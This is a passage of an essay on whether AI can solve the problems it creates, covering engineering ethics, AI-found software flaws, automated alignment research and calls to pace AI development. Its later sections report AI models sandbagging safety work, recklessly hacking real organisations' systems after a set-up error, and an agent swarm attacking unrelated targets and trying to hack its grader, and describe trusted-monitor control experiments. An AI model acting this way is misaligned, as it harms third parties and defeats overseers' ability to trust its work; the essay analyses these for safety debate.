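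An engineer who overrules a client's requirements may also be acting undemocratically, by putting personal values in place of the public's, as Howard Scott's technocrats proposed to do on a national scale. Cech writes that she only wants engineers to meet the duties they already have, not a return to the technocracy of the 1920s.

Teachers also raise practical objections. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) mentions fears that students will lose interest, that courses will become political and that instructors will find the work unmanageable. It proposes adding ethics to even the most mathematical computing courses, and leaves open whether these fears will come true. Michigan told the designer of its new course to "avoid preaching".

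The defence justifies teaching defined problems first, but not postponing the other questions until the end of the degree or omitting them. Toronto's early lessons suggest that students can begin both in the same year. They could size the beam one week and use the same arithmetic to compare the bridge with a ferry the next.

Leaving these questions until graduates start work is a poor alternative. Abdalla and colleagues discuss 2023 research by David Widder and colleagues, which found that software engineers who noticed ethical problems often lacked the power to deal with them. Michigan's students seem to have expected this, and wanted to know how to object when an employer asks for something unethical, so their teachers added practice in what to say.

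## Can AI solve the problems AI creates?

Marc Andreessen answered yes in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, four months before his manifesto. He called AI "quite possibly the most important—and best—thing our civilization has ever created" (Shin, 2023). Andreessen and Casado (2023) repeat his promise that it can "make everything we care about better". Andreessen argued that if criminals use AI to break into computers or design germs, defenders should use AI to stop them. He dismissed the fear that AI itself might turn on people, because he thought a machine has no goals of its own.

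Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI systems to be "among our best tools for defending against AI" that other people build carelessly or use maliciously (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). But he thinks the size of the danger depends on how developers train and test their models, and on what governments require of them. His view is close to the modest claim, while Andreessen applies the strong claim to AI.

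AI is a special case because the remedy may improve as fast as the problem grows. A more powerful car engine did nothing to improve the catalytic converter, but a model that is better at writing cyberattacks is usually better at writing defences too. This gives optimists a reason for hope that they lack with carbon removal, which lags far behind emissions. But a good model is not enough, because security teams struggle to act on everything it finds and AI safety researchers struggle to tell whether it is right.

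### A study that MIT disowned

For a few months, the most striking figure in favour of the broad claim came from materials science. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, reported that a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 of its scientists, group by group in random order. The tool suggested new compounds, and the scientists chose which to test. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Daron Acemoglu and his MIT colleague David Autor praised the work.

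In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew the materials industry asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked. They could not find an answer that satisfied them, so they took the matter to MIT, which reviewed it confidentially. In May the university publicly disowned the data and asked for the paper to be removed from the public server where Toner-Rodgers had posted it. MIT did not say what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy.

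The study therefore provides no evidence either way about AI's effect on materials science. Even Pajot, a critic of techno-solutionism, found the 44% figure plausible, which shows how easily people accept a precise number. Trials of AI tutors have had mixed results and most estimates of AI's climate savings rest on assumptions, so Andreessen's claim about "everything" has to be tested one use at a time.

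### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as read other people's files. AI models can now find these mistakes and write exploits, the code an attacker needs to take advantage of them.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release publicly. It gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration calls for this order of events. The defenders had exclusive use of this class of model for about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

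The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This is unfavorable for Glasswing because defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers need to exploit them. But a defender with a thousand suspected flaws can use exploits to learn which are dangerous and fix those first.

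Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws to its developers. The developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). But a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. This comparison used to take a skilled person hours or days, and AI shortens it. Millions of website owners therefore had to install the fixes before attackers finished their comparison.

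Word of the flaws had also leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks. On the evidence so far, AI helped the defenders more than the attackers. The flaws existed before anyone had an AI model, and the people who reported them wanted them fixed.

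Rushed repairs can also cause failures. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, but the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's failure to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Nobody has made the same link for the other outages, so AI was at most an indirect cause of one of them.

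A better model may not help. Suppose a company's engineers can test and install 20 patches a week, and AI tools find 50 flaws a week. The list of unrepaired flaws then grows by 30 a week and passes 1,500 within a year. A model that finds flaws twice as fast only makes the list grow faster. If the engineers skip testing to save time, some patches will break something.

AI can also increase the number of patches, since it can write and test many itself. In the long run AI may favour defenders, who can use it to search their own code before releasing it. But a hospital can't restart its equipment whenever a patch arrives, and many small websites have nobody to install one. Sarewitz and Nelson's rules predict this difficulty. Finding a flaw with AI is much like vaccinating someone, because the tool does most of the job and anyone can check the result, but installing the patch depends on the institution.

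### Asking AI to make AI safe

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Few people work on it, and the models they study improve every few months, so several companies plan to have AI do much of the research.

OpenAI announced the most ambitious version of this idea in July 2023. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run many copies of it to work out how to align systems more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured and set a four-year deadline.

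That December the team published an experiment on its central worry, that people would one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Since no such system existed, the researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They had a model about as good as GPT-2, from 2019, label examples, some of them wrongly, and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. If GPT-4 had copied the weak model, it would have performed at GPT-2's level. On language tasks, with some adjustments to the training, it avoided some of the weak model's mistakes and came close to GPT-3.5. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires.

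In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike publicly complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic to continue the work. Supporters of the plan have since come to see it as more urgent. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) write that automating safety research might become necessary if automated AI development outpaces people's ability to reduce its risks.

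The best evidence that AI could do such work comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each model had eight research tasks and 40 hours on a single powerful AI chip. The model only described the experiments, and a separate AI system wrote the code and ran them, so the model's programming skill made no difference. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to attempt the tasks on the same terms, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

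Each model's multiplier compared how much computing an expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as an expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

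Jaffe and Sherburn's other measure, the quality of the final result regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and that pace has not increased. They also chose tasks in which quick experiments show whether an idea works. Much of the work of making models more capable can be tested this way, as can some safety work. One of the eight tasks involved protecting a model against prompts designed to make it misbehave. But nobody can run a quick experiment to learn whether a future model would deceive its developers.

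Baig and colleagues tested this harder kind of judgement. They asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals and discuss their disagreements, then kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers' preferences were clear. They estimate that a human researcher agrees with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points, so it may have done barely better than chance. Another weakness of the test is that a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

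Claude Fable 5 is older than Opus 5.5, and a newer model might do better on these proposals. If the difference between the two tests is real, though, it undermines the hope that safety will keep pace, because the same models would speed up work on AI's capabilities more than work on its safety.

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the main reason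 for reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

Their review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR had far more access for its work in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning of AI taking over AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its rivals. Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's conclusions.

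### An untrusted system checking itself

The obvious objection is that developers would be relying on AI they cannot yet trust to judge whether other AI is trustworthy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a danger called diffuse sandbagging, in which a model spreads deliberately poor work thinly over many tasks. A model that did this in safety research could hold the field back for years, and each piece of bad work would look like an honest mistake. Even a model without hidden aims may produce convincing but false research if its training rewarded it for pleasing whoever graded its answers. The same report includes a section in which Claude reviews Anthropic's assessment of Claude's own risks.

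Leike has long replied that judging research is easier than doing it. That is true of a mathematical proof or a software patch, but less true of the proposals Baig and colleagues used, on which experienced people often disagreed even after discussion.

In 2023 researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit in California, tested whether a weaker model they trusted could catch a stronger one they assumed was working against them. They told GPT-4 to write programs and sometimes to hide a security hole in them. GPT-3.5 then scored how suspicious each program looked, and a small number of human reviewers checked the most suspicious ones. This worked substantially better than simpler safeguards. But a security hole is easier to recognise than a subtly misleading research result, and the method should work less well as the gap in ability between the two models grows.

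Anthropic has used one of its models to check others on a very large scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed signs of this and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. This counts against Andreessen's argument that a machine without goals can't turn on anyone, because a model can attack a stranger's computer whether or not it has goals.

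Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. While collecting material to share with METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of records, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records. Simple filters picked out 9.2 million, and Claude read those. At five minutes each, reading them would take a person nearly 400 years of full-time work. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

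Catching all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A reviewer that misses a quarter of such incidents would still catch all four about a third of the time (0.75<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.32). All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a different kind of incident might have been harder to spot. The episode supports using AI to check AI, provided that somebody else checks too, because the gap in the first search was found only when Anthropic was preparing to show its records to outsiders.

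### Developers who ask for law and delay

Many people who build AI do not want to rely on AI alone. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development.

Their employers' leaders followed in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably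 to his essay.

Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, so he now believes that one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His argument for a legal delay therefore relies partly on more technology, which researchers would use the extra time to develop.

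In November Amodei proposed that the law should require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees, much as supervisors work inside some banks. He also proposed that it limit how fast AI can improve itself and let governments control the pace of the most advanced development. He still considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

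Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, a delay Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

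At the rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured, the leading models' efficiency in choosing experiments rises by about 11% in 14 days and by 58% to 98% in 60 to 90 days. The longer wait would therefore matter much more than the 14-day one if every leading company had to observe it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay, and everyone else continues their research too.

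Critics see self-interest in these proposals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Andreessen made the same charge against AI companies in 2023, warning that some people who called for regulation sincerely feared AI while others hoped to profit from rules that kept out competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace.

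Anthropic's conduct gives the critics some support. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents examples listed by Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode, along with Amodei's reply. Anthropic had shared with Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. It had also written to Congress blaming the hacking incidents on the faulty set-up and denying that they were evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled both better, but answered that it had also made sacrifices for safety, such as delaying the Mythos model and supporting a Californian AI safety law when regulation was unpopular.

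Amodei's November proposals are harder to explain as regulatory capture. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says that complying with it should not protect a company that carelessly causes harm. Rules for the most advanced developers would also burden Anthropic before any small start-up. A compulsory wait for everyone would help the leader stay ahead, but without one the leader would be the first to use its best model to build a better one. The employees' letter is less open to suspicion than Amodei's essays, though its signatories presumably also gain if their companies do well.

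The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Amodei from the other side. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's positions on state law and liability but thinks he asserts, without argument, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that this will hold for much more capable ones. If he is right, the extra time will help only if researchers find new methods.
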